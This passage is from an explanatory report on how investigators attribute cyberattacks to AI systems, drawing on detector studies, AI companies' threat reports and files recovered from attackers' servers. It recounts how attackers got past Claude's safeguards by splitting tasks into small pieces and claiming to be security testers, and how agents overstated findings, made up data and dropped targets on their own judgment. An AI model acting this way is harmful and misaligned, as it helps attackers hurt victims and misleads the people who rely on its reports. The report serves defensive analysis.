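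Mixed authorship causes a different error. Orel and colleagues trained a detector to put human code that a model had rewritten or completed in its own category, but it labelled 58 per cent of these samples as entirely AI-written. An attacker who asked a chatbot to tidy up an old script could therefore appear to have had AI write all of it.

Programmers often compile code into machine instructions before using it, which removes comments and most names. Bisztray and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human programmers can still be identified from compiled code, less accurately than from source code but well above chance. They did not test whether the same is true of models. Web developers routinely compress JavaScript by shortening names and removing comments. Tihanyi and colleagues' classifier still reached about 84 per cent accuracy on such code when choosing among 20 models, so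 some of a model's style lies in how it organises a program. They did not test the classifier against people who deliberately imitate another model's style.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), the closest research on malware, compares malicious scripts written by models with real ones. The scripts are in PowerShell, a command language for Windows, and are compared by their text and by what they do on an isolated test machine. The models' scripts often differed considerably in wording from the real samples but did the same harmful things. A new script may therefore match nothing in an analyst's collection even though its behaviour is familiar. The comparison does not measure how often anyone could tell the two groups apart.

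### What a flag is worth

Even with a good detector, the chance that a flagged script contains AI code depends on how common AI code is among the scripts tested. The table shows the results for 10,000 attack scripts, using a hypothetical detector that catches 95 per cent of scripts containing AI code and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | If 5% contain AI code | If 60% contain AI code |
|---|---|---|
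| Scripts with AI code | 500 | 6,000 |
| Correct flags | 475 | 5,700 |
| Scripts without AI code | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| Wrong flags | 475 | 200 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 50% | About 97% |

The detector is the same in both columns, with a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. Only the base rate has changed.

Whether a flag can be trusted depends more on the detector's false-positive rate than on its catch rate. Xu and colleagues' detector caught roughly 48 per cent of AI scripts in their own test files and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the others. At the 5 per cent base rate, about 72 per cent of such a detector's flags would be correct, making them more trustworthy than the 95 per cent detector's. If the 95 per cent detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of human attack scripts, because it had never seen such code before, only 20 per cent of its flags would be correct. That false-positive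 rate is also invented, but Orel and colleagues' results make a rise of that size plausible.

### When AI-written code is ordinary

The example shows that a flag is more likely to be correct as AI spreads, but a correct flag then gives less information about the attacker.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI coding tools are rare, and that 30 per cent of unskilled attackers use them but only 10 per cent of skilled ones. Knowing that an attacker used AI then triples the odds that the attacker is unskilled. Once 90 per cent of unskilled attackers and 85 per cent of skilled ones use AI, the same knowledge raises those odds by only about 6 per cent, so AI use is almost useless as an indicator of skill.

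Tracing code to an AI also gives investigators almost no information about whether the attack needed AI. A skilled programmer may use a model to save an hour on a script they could have written themselves, or the attackers may have copied the AI-written part from a public project. To show that the attack depended on AI, investigators would need other evidence, such as signs that the attackers had failed at the same task without a model.

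Widespread use of AI also makes detectors harder to test. Xu and colleagues used repositories created before 2022 because they could be reasonably confident that people had written the code. But these files resemble current human code less each year, and newer files may contain unlabelled AI code. Telling models apart may also become harder. Tihanyi and colleagues note a concern among researchers that models trained on one another's output will converge in style.

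### What a court, an insurer or a government could do with the result

An expert could reasonably tell a court that a script resembles AI-written code, if the expert also gave the method's error rates on similar code. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), which deals with written text, recommends testing a method on the same genre as the disputed material, reporting the uncertainty, and describing the degree of AI involvement instead of giving a yes-or-no label. For a malicious script, that would mean testing on malicious scripts in the same programming language, and none of the studies above gives a false-positive rate for those. A court should not treat a detector's flag as proof that a defendant used AI, and still less as proof that the defendant wrote the script, since many people use the same model.

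An insurer could make better use of a detector on thousands of claims than on one. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gives a way to correct the flagged share for the detector's known errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the example with a 5 per cent base rate, the detector flags 9.5 per cent of scripts, and the formula gives (9.5 − 5) / (95 − 5), which is 5 per cent. An insurer could therefore estimate how common AI code was even though each flag had only an even chance of being right. When AI code is rare, the estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the real rate were 8 per cent, the true share of AI code would be under 2 per cent. If a policy treated AI-assisted attacks differently from others, a flag alone would be a poor reason to refuse a claim.

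A government could use a model's name as a lead, for example to decide which AI company to ask first to search its logs. It could not safely accuse a company or country on that basis, because the right model might not be on the classifier's list, and even a correct match would not show who had been using the model.

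## What do AI companies' own reports prove?

The company that runs an AI model can search its records for the conversation that produced a script, while outsiders can only guess from the script's style which model wrote it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat-intelligence reports that draw on such records, and many public claims about AI's role in particular attacks come from these reports. The reports are strong evidence of what a customer asked a model to do, but weaker evidence of who the customer was and what then happened to the target.

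### What a company can see

Every account has an email address, a record of its connection times and IP addresses, and usually a payment method. The company may also hold the prompts and answers, unless the customer has an exemption.

The records are more detailed when the model works as an agent, because its commands (tool calls) and their results pass through the company's computers. In the invented case of Harrow Freight, a full transcript could contain all 4,000 commands and what Harrow's server returned.

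Companies also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts that collected Claude's answers to train rival models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributed these campaigns to particular Chinese AI labs with high confidence, based on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern.

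Shared payments and timing are good evidence that one operator controls several accounts, but they don't identify the operator. For that, a company needs evidence linking the accounts to activity outside its platform. OpenAI (2025) had such evidence when it banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the link was an overlap with research by the security company Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. Outsiders can partly check both links because other companies had published their side of the evidence.

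Some users reveal who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in the city of Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic did not explain how it knew this, but people tell chatbots such things when they want help with a job application.

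### What a company cannot see

A company's records cover only its own service, and attackers often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played the invented partners, a small model from another company suggested replies for the human staff, and a third model made the pictures. An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model for the most incriminating step, and there may be no company log of that step.

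The company also can't directly see what happens to the target. It sees a command's result only if the result comes back to the model. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that it can't observe an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion) once it goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI saw even less. OpenAI had banned a group of Russian accounts that mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, it did not see the operators making campaign material. Its records therefore contained the operators' own account of their success, written for a superior they presumably wanted to impress.

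Resold and stolen access can hide the person behind the request. Anthropic's customers connect their software to Claude with API keys, which work like passwords, and anyone who steals a key can use it. The September report gives several examples:

- A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, so the traffic was mixed with that of the keys' real owners.
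- Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- One account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.
- A platform for biology researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent its requests through a service that kept no data.

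In the first two cases, a simple search of the logs would have pointed to a victim.

Attackers may not know which model they used, so they could name the wrong one even in an honest confession. According to the September report, one group sold cheap access to what it said was Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic also accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Google found in February 2026 that Xanthorox, an underground service sold as an independent model, ran on other companies' models.

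### The GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

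The attackers had built a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. The framework connected Claude to ordinary open-source testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and kept track of progress from one session to the next.

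A person chose the targets. Claude then surveyed their systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. It also kept notes, which let another operator take over. People approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic saw evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

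Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. The company believed this was the first documented case of an AI carrying out a large-scale cyberattack mostly without human intervention.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything the model told them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

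A transcript in which Claude claims to have broken into a database does not prove that it did. The raw output of a command is better evidence, and the victim's records would be the best. Anthropic had good reason to separate the 30 targets from the handful of confirmed break-ins, but it did not explain how it had confirmed the break-ins.

### The criticism and the replies

Security researchers objected within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Without them, other organisations could not search their own systems for the attackers, and nobody could compare the case with known hacking groups.

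The attackers' use of common open-source tools may justify leaving out file hashes, which would also have matched the work of legitimate testers, but it doesn't justify leaving out server addresses. Beaumont himself thought that existing defences would probably detect such tools. The report mentions dedicated systems for running commands and a way of having a target's computer send a signal back to confirm that an exploit worked. Both need an internet address, and Anthropic probably saw some of those addresses in the tool calls. It shared information privately with affected organisations, which may have helped them but didn't help outsiders check the account. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of the cases in its September 2026 report.

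Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that often refuse or fail when other people use them. The report partly answers this doubt, because it says the operators hid their purpose by splitting up the work and lying about their jobs, and that Claude did often fail. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. If "a handful" means about five, the attackers breached roughly one target in six.

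A bigger problem with the figure is that Anthropic did not define what it was counting. It gave working times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. Measured by time, the human share was between 1 and 14 per cent, and probably about 3 to 5 per cent if the longer jobs also took longer to review. That is below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, though the two could still be compatible because people did more at the start of each campaign. But counting hours, requests or decisions would each give a different percentage, and people made some of the most important decisions.

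The estimate also probably leaves out work that Anthropic couldn't see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers spend 40 hours away from Claude building their framework and checking results, and one hour giving instructions while Claude works for 30 hours. Claude would account for 97 per cent of the hours in Anthropic's records but 42 per cent of the total.

Anthropic wrote that the speed of the operation "proves" that the model was working autonomously. At its peak, the activity included thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. (Anthropic's shorter public announcement first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day.) As with Harrow's burst of commands, the speed rules out a person typing but not an ordinary program working through a fixed list. Anthropic also pointed out that the attackers had fed Claude large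 amounts of data and received little text, and took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing the stolen data itself. Asking for a one-line summary of a long document produces the same pattern. The transcripts would be much better evidence on both points. Anthropic presumably has them but published no excerpts.

The report also gives no reasons for blaming the Chinese state, and no level of confidence. The choice of targets and the handover to other teams fit state espionage, but neither points to China in particular. A month earlier, OpenAI had explained that it thought phishing accounts on its service served Chinese intelligence because the operators wrote in Chinese, they targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and their activity overlapped with groups already under investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic referred back to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This weaker phrase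 may just be looser wording, but it is closer to what the published evidence supports.

Critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. The report on GTG-1002 ends by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence, and it advises security teams to experiment with AI. The report drew considerable attention, and a congressional committee soon asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. None of this shows that the account is false. Inventing the campaign would have been risky, because Anthropic had told the authorities and affected organisations about it, and they could have contradicted it.

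On balance, the report is good evidence that someone used Claude to attack many organisations and that Claude did a large part of the technical work. The figure of "80 to 90 per cent" is best read as a rough impression, and the link to the Chinese state is best read as an assertion that outsiders can't assess.

### How later reports compare

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, from hacking to biological research. It is far more detailed than the report on GTG-1002. For several cases it lists internet addresses, domains or other indicators, along with the operators' aliases and the names of their malware.

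Anthropic also varies its wording from case to case. It wrote that its attribution of a Russian espionage operation was "consistent with" public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. It described the data thieves as suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. It traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had paid for the articles and found no evidence that a government had directed them. It used "high confidence" only for its accusations against Chinese AI labs. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also used cautious wording, calling the uses "allegedly malicious" and the espionage campaign "suspected Russia-linked".

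Anthropic's use of minimums and ranges shows where it was estimating. The activist with the stolen keys had 42 targets, got inside at least 14, and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data. The report also often separates what the hackers did from what they said they had done. For example, the data thieves "claimed" they could remotely control electric-car chargers in people's homes, but Anthropic did not endorse the claim.

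OpenAI's 2026 reports are mostly about other kinds of misuse. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are mainly scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posted that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. The report includes screenshots of X posts that contained text and images from ChatGPT, and explains why OpenAI suspected a link to the Chinese state. For the second group, the reasons included vocabulary typical of China's public security system and requests for risk assessments of protests. OpenAI still wrote that it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation".

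Google has a wider view than the other two. Besides Gemini's records, Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the victims, so it can sometimes see both the attacker's requests and the damage. Google also sometimes gives its reasons for small inferences. For example, APT27, a group with links to China, used Gemini to help develop a tool for managing a network of devices. Google concluded that the network was probably meant to hide the origin of attacks, because the tool was set to pass traffic through three relays, while an ordinary VPN usually has one. In the same report, Google printed part of a prompt in which a hacker asked Gemini to act as a security expert. The group's November 2026 report covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

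| Report | What it includes | What it leaves out | How firmly it identifies those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Stages of the attack; estimated shares of the work | Victims' names, transcripts, indicators of compromise, reasons for the attribution | "Chinese state-sponsored", with no confidence level |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Indicators for several cases, aliases, malware names, methods | The names of most victims | From "suspected" to "high confidence", depending on the case |
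| OpenAI, June 2026 | Screenshots of posts; reasons for suspecting China | The name of the Chinese company that probably ran one campaign | "Likely", with an open admission that the exact affiliation is unknown |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Part of a prompt, code samples, descriptions of malware | The criminals, the software and the full script in the zero-day case | Names some groups; "high confidence" that AI helped with the zero-day |

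Influence operations are easier to document than hacking because the posts they produce are public. OpenAI can reprint those posts without harming anyone, while Anthropic could not safely publish a working exploit or the name of a company that has just lost its customers' data, so some secrecy in reports about hacking is unavoidable. That doesn't explain why Anthropic left out its reasons for blaming China, since OpenAI gave the reasons for its own attributions without exposing a victim.

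### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

An alarming report can also advertise a company's AI. When Anthropic wrote that attackers could now use AI agents to "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers", it was also telling potential customers how capable such agents are. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which announced the November tracker, described the threat and promoted Google's AI security product. Such reports may also support a company's case for the laws it favours.

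A company also has reasons to reassure people, because it doesn't want customers or governments to think that its product is dangerous or its systems insecure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) stated that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining "novel offensive capability" from its models. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, published the next month, described a fundamental change, but the two reports differ much more in tone than in fact. GTG-1002 also relied on familiar tools, and Anthropic wrote that the attackers' framework concentrated on connecting those tools and not on new capabilities. OpenAI emphasised that the methods were old, while Anthropic emphasised that a model could now carry them out with little help.

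Anthropic's September report reassured readers that the company had found no misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. Strong safeguards would explain this, but so would the limited access to Mythos or a failure to detect misuse. Anthropic also wrote that one criminal group had tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. That is plausible, but only Anthropic is in a position to know. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* assured readers that the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI also had a stake in its June report, since some of the accounts it exposed had been claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

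The accusations against Chinese labs raise a further problem because those labs compete with Anthropic. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that a rival's model is partly a copy of Claude, or that the rival secretly hands over its users' data.

Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more weight. In the September report, Anthropic acknowledged that the people behind the biology platform had regained access to Claude within days of a ban, and that Claude had sometimes recognised the harm in the dating-app conversations but continued in its role. OpenAI has published an account of how its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The caveat about Claude's invented findings also deserves some extra weight, but less, because it reassured readers that fully autonomous attacks were not yet practical.

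The cases in these reports are not a fair sample of misuse. Anthropic described the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, not typical ones. Its earlier study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is broader, but it includes only people the company caught.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. Affected organisations that Anthropic notified could compare its account with their own records, but the report does not name them. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the autonomy figure, and Anthropic has not set out its case for Chinese involvement, so outsiders cannot examine that either.

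The September report contains more that outsiders can check. A company can search its records for the addresses that Anthropic listed. A match would suggest that the same attackers had been there, but it would not show that Claude had helped them. In July 2026, Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi method that the Russian spies used to steal data and deliver malware. This supports Anthropic's description of the method, but not its claims about how much of the work Claude did.

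In another case, the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The conclusion about who was responsible therefore doesn't rest on Anthropic's logs alone.

Google's May report contains a claim that others can test. It concerns PROMPTSPY, Android malware first discovered by the security company ESET, which sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and carries out the taps that Gemini suggests. The malware contains the prompt and the name of the Gemini model it contacts, so anyone with a sample can confirm that it uses AI without seeing Google's logs. Most attacks don't leave this evidence, because attackers use the model to help write the code beforehand and the code then runs without it.

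Readers of OpenAI's June report could have confirmed that the posts on X existed, but only OpenAI could match them to what ChatGPT had produced. If it gave an independent reviewer the outputs and their times, the reviewer could check whether each one came before its post. For hacking, a reviewer could compare the times and commands in Anthropic's transcripts with a victim's logs, without either side publishing them. If thousands of commands matched in the right order, it would be hard to doubt that the Claude session and the break-in were the same event. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 mentions no such comparison, though the company may have made one privately.

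### Who shares the evidence

Companies already share some evidence in private. Anthropic passed information to governments, victims and other AI labs in several of its September cases. For the dating apps, it told other AI companies how the operators had used their models, and gave Apple and Google details that could help identify the apps in their stores. Sharing can fill gaps in what each company sees, because recipients can search their own records. The published results usually don't include what the recipients found.

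The distillation cases are an exception because other parties have made public statements about them. Just Security reported that OpenAI had told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI's records are separate from Anthropic's, so its statement corroborates Anthropic's account, although the two companies have a similar interest in making the accusation.

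eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a joint advisory that the three US agencies issued on 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic named seven labs. Both lists include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. The agencies also named StepFun, while Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The difference suggests that the agencies did not simply copy Anthropic's findings, but they may still have relied heavily on logs from the AI companies. If so, the two lists agree partly because they are based on the same evidence.

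## What do attackers' own servers and malware reveal?

An AI company holds one copy of the conversation between an attacker and its model. The attacker's computer often holds another, because agent software such as Claude Code saves each session so the user can resume it later. In 2026 security researchers repeatedly found such records on attackers' servers, often in an open directory, a folder on a web server that lists its contents to anyone who visits the address. Attackers deliver malware and collect stolen data through servers that victims' machines can reach, and some had left their working files on the same servers.

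These files can be much stronger evidence than coding style, because a long transcript of a model choosing each command very probably means that a model was involved or that someone forged the transcript. In the invented case of Harrow Freight, a session history that matched the server's logs and listed an ordinary public model would also weaken the forum post's claim about a leaked one.

| File | What it can show | What it leaves open |
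|---|---|---|
| An agent's session history | Instructions, commands and results, in order | Whether other sessions are missing; who was typing |
| Configuration file | Which model the software requested | Which model answered, if a reseller stood in between |
| API key | Which service the attackers used and, with that company's help, which account | Whether they had stolen the key |
| Plans written by a model | That a model helped with the design | Whether anyone carried out the plan |
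| List of targets | Whom the attackers had in their sights | Whom they broke into |

### Did a model write the malware?

In December 2025 the research team at the security company Check Point found a few samples of unfamiliar malware for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. In the first of Check Point Research's two posts titled *VoidLink*, the team attributed the malware to highly expert "developers" and took its thorough documentation as a sign that they meant to sell it. The team initially thought that several people had probably spent months on the project.

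The developer's mistakes then exposed an open directory of source code, plans and helper files from TRAE, an AI coding program made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. TRAE creates these helper files automatically, and they preserve key parts of what the user told the model. In the second post, *VoidLink* (2026), Check Point Research concluded that a model had written almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction. The model had also written most of the documentation that had looked like the work of a business.

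The plans described three teams working for more than 30 weeks, but the earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report dated 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is about 12,500 lines a day, far more than a small team could write by hand. The code also closely followed the plans' detailed style rules. When the researchers gave the recovered plans to a model in TRAE and told it to build the program stage by stage, the result resembled the real source code in structure and content.

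The last test is weaker than it sounds. Check Point Research pointed out that the plans left little room for interpretation, so human programmers who followed them might also have produced similar code. The speed of the work makes human programmers implausible. The starting date is less certain because it comes from the developer's own files, but someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, by the end of the week. The researchers had also watched the malware grow much faster than the plans allowed for. The explanation without a model would be that a hidden team wrote most of the code earlier and then released it in stages beside a fake plan, and nothing in the published evidence suggests this.

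Check Point Research named the tool, TRAE, but not the model that ran inside it. The samples looked like unfinished builds, not widely deployed malware, so the evidence concerns how someone made the malware and not how they used it on a victim. The developer used the paid version of TRAE, so ByteDance may have account and payment records that would resolve some of the remaining questions.

### Which model did the attackers use?

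A configuration file or session history can show the exact version of a model, which no classifier in the studies of coding style could identify reliably. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four groups that had left their AI infrastructure openly accessible on web servers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's coverage, lists several of the models used in attacks between May and August.

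One group, working in Spanish and English, used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to attack health care organisations in Argentina and compromised at least 15 of them. The group used one Claude Code agent to direct the steps of an attack and another to carry them out. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly using Claude Opus 4.8 but also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. The other two groups, one Indonesian-speaking and one Russian-speaking, had less technical skill but still compromised multiple targets.

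Even an exact model name in an attacker's files may not identify the model used. The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through a proxy service in China that relayed its requests, and Anthropic had already caught one such service secretly supplying a different model. A file on the group's server could therefore show that the group had requested Opus 4.8, but only Anthropic or the proxy's owner could confirm that Opus 4.8 had processed the requests. Anthropic did not comment to WIRED before publication.

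Recovered transcripts don't always include the name of every model either. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a group with links to China that used DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes the second model as unidentified. CrowdStrike may know the model's name and have chosen not to publish it.

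### How complete are the files?

Investigators can recover from an exposed server only what is on it when they look. The VAPOR PANDA attackers directed their agents from a controller, a central server running an open-source framework called ARTEX. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), this controller exposed its tools, target files and agent transcripts only intermittently. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts, but a missing session could contain the most important step, or show that a person did work that seems, from the surviving sessions, to be an agent's. The VoidLink evidence has a smaller gap of the same kind, since Check Point Research had TRAE's helper files but not the full conversation.

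CrowdStrike could check the transcripts against its threat-hunting team's own observations of VAPOR PANDA. Starting on 17 October, the team had seen attacks coming from the controller over 11 days, against organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny noted that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings.

How researchers find a server also matters. Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, found one in early 2026 because a compromised computer was communicating with it. The server belonged to UAT-10147, Talos's label for a Chinese-speaking criminal group that steals data and manipulates search results for profit. The compromised computer ties the server to a real break-in, whereas files found in a general search of the internet could belong to a student, a tester or someone else who never attacked anybody. CyberInsider reported that the server's open directory contained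 malware, scripts, tools and a list of about 170,000 web addresses. The list is good evidence of the group's ambitions but poor evidence of how many victims it had, since attackers can collect addresses automatically and may fail at, or never try, most of them.

According to ReversingLabs, Talos researcher Joey Chen reported on 20 August that UAT-10147 used agentic AI, not just a chatbot for simple scripts. The open directory probably made it possible to tell the difference. A script looks much the same whether its author pasted it from a chatbot or an agent wrote and ran it, but the surrounding files can show how the pieces worked together.

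An attacker's server may also hold evidence that exists nowhere else. In November 2026 the security company Acronis described a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, named after the operator's system, reports that commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to do the hacking. The operator used models on local machines for that. An AI company searching its own logs for this attacker would have found infrastructure work and refusals, and might reasonably have concluded that it had stopped the attacks.

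### Did the AI make a difference?

Even if a transcript proves that a model issued the commands in a break-in, the attackers may not have needed one. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told WIRED that the four groups used no new exploits. They went after common, preventable security problems, quickly and in large numbers, and people still did some of the initial probing. An ordinary hacker with ordinary tools could probably have carried out any one of those break-ins.

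CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to a larger campaign is "not engineering complexity" but the budget for tokens, meaning the cost of running the models (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). It reasoned that the two groups with simple software had still broken into "numerous organizations". This is plausible, but it would be much more convincing with a count of how many organisations the same people broke into before they had agents. Nobody had reported on these groups before, so there is no public record to compare with.

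Token counts don't settle the question either. Trent wrote that VAPOR PANDA's agents used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in a single intrusion, which is hard to reconcile with a person using a chatbot now and then. But an agent typically rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so input tokens add up quickly even when it is making no progress.

Acronis found plenty of evidence that the BOSSAI agents hindered their operator by fabricating information, making frequent mistakes and producing too much data. They had instructions not to bother the operator, and they decided on their own to skip a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. Acronis nevertheless confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, with the theft of medical and personal data. The agents probably did widen the campaign, since one person could hardly have pursued hundreds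 of organisations at once by hand. It is less clear whether they caused the successful breaches, because an operator able to build such a system might have managed a few break-ins alone.

VoidLink is the best evidence that AI made a real difference, since the developer had a working program within about a week, though the developer seems to have already known a great deal. Check Point Research inferred that the developer gave the model a design file and a small existing body of code to start from. The model saved an expert a lot of time, but the files can't show how much it would have helped a beginner.

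### Who was behind the server?

Session histories are less useful for identifying people. On 7 October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* described the theft of data from South Korean financial institutions. Bot Mutiny, summarising a BleepingComputer article, wrote that researchers had found Claude Code session histories and Claude's memory files in the attacker's open directories. These files were direct evidence of the tools used, but CrowdStrike still called the attacker "unknown" in its title.

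Three weeks later CrowdStrike did name a group, VAPOR PANDA, for another campaign that used ARTEX. CrowdStrike shouldn't have identified the group by the framework, because ARTEX is open source and anyone can download it. A model used by thousands of companies and millions of people is an even weaker clue. Investigators still have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as infrastructure that a known group has used before or victims that fit one government's interests. VAPOR PANDA's targets included foreign ministries on several continents and US semiconductor and defence organisations, which suits espionage better than theft for money.

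Security companies have made only modest claims about who the other groups are. CrowdStrike's four groups are known by the languages they worked in, which narrows down who they might be but doesn't reveal anyone's nationality or employer. Acronis put the BOSSAI operator in Taiwan and was unsure of any affiliation. In its summary, Acronis presumed that the aim was to make money, but in its introduction it called the attacks "persistent espionage campaigns", so a reader who saw only the introduction could easily get the motive wrong.

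It is also hard to tell how many people were involved. VoidLink's plans mentioned three teams that apparently never existed, and Check Point Research wrote only that a single person "likely" did the work. Investigators could also count too few people, because several people can share one account and one agent.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware, like PROMPTSPY, contacts a model while running on the victim's computer. An earlier example is LAMEHUG, which CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported in July 2025. According to VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, LAMEHUG queried Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face to survey the victim's system and collect documents. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Hugging Face hosts such models and lets programs send them requests.

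As with PROMPTSPY, the model's name was in the code, where anyone with a sample could read it. It is hard to think of better evidence for the narrow question of which model a piece of malware was built to use.

The sample contains less about what happened on a particular computer. The model supplies its answer only when the malware asks, and the same request can produce different answers on different days. Analysts who run LAMEHUG in a laboratory may therefore not see the commands that ran on a victim's machine, and a sample alone can't show that the request got through at all. For that they would need the victim's records or those of the service that ran the model. (They would also need to know that somebody had used the malware in an attack, which is not a safe assumption, given how few of Unit 42's AI-related samples had turned up on customers' computers.)

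The model's name in the code also doesn't show who or what wrote LAMEHUG, because a program can consult a model whether or not a model wrote it. Ordinary malware was surveying computers and copying their documents long before language models existed, so the model may have contributed little to the outcome. VPN Central links the malware to Fancy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, but the choice of Qwen is not evidence for that link. An access key would be more helpful, if the malware contained one, because it would lead to an account.

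### The careless ones get caught

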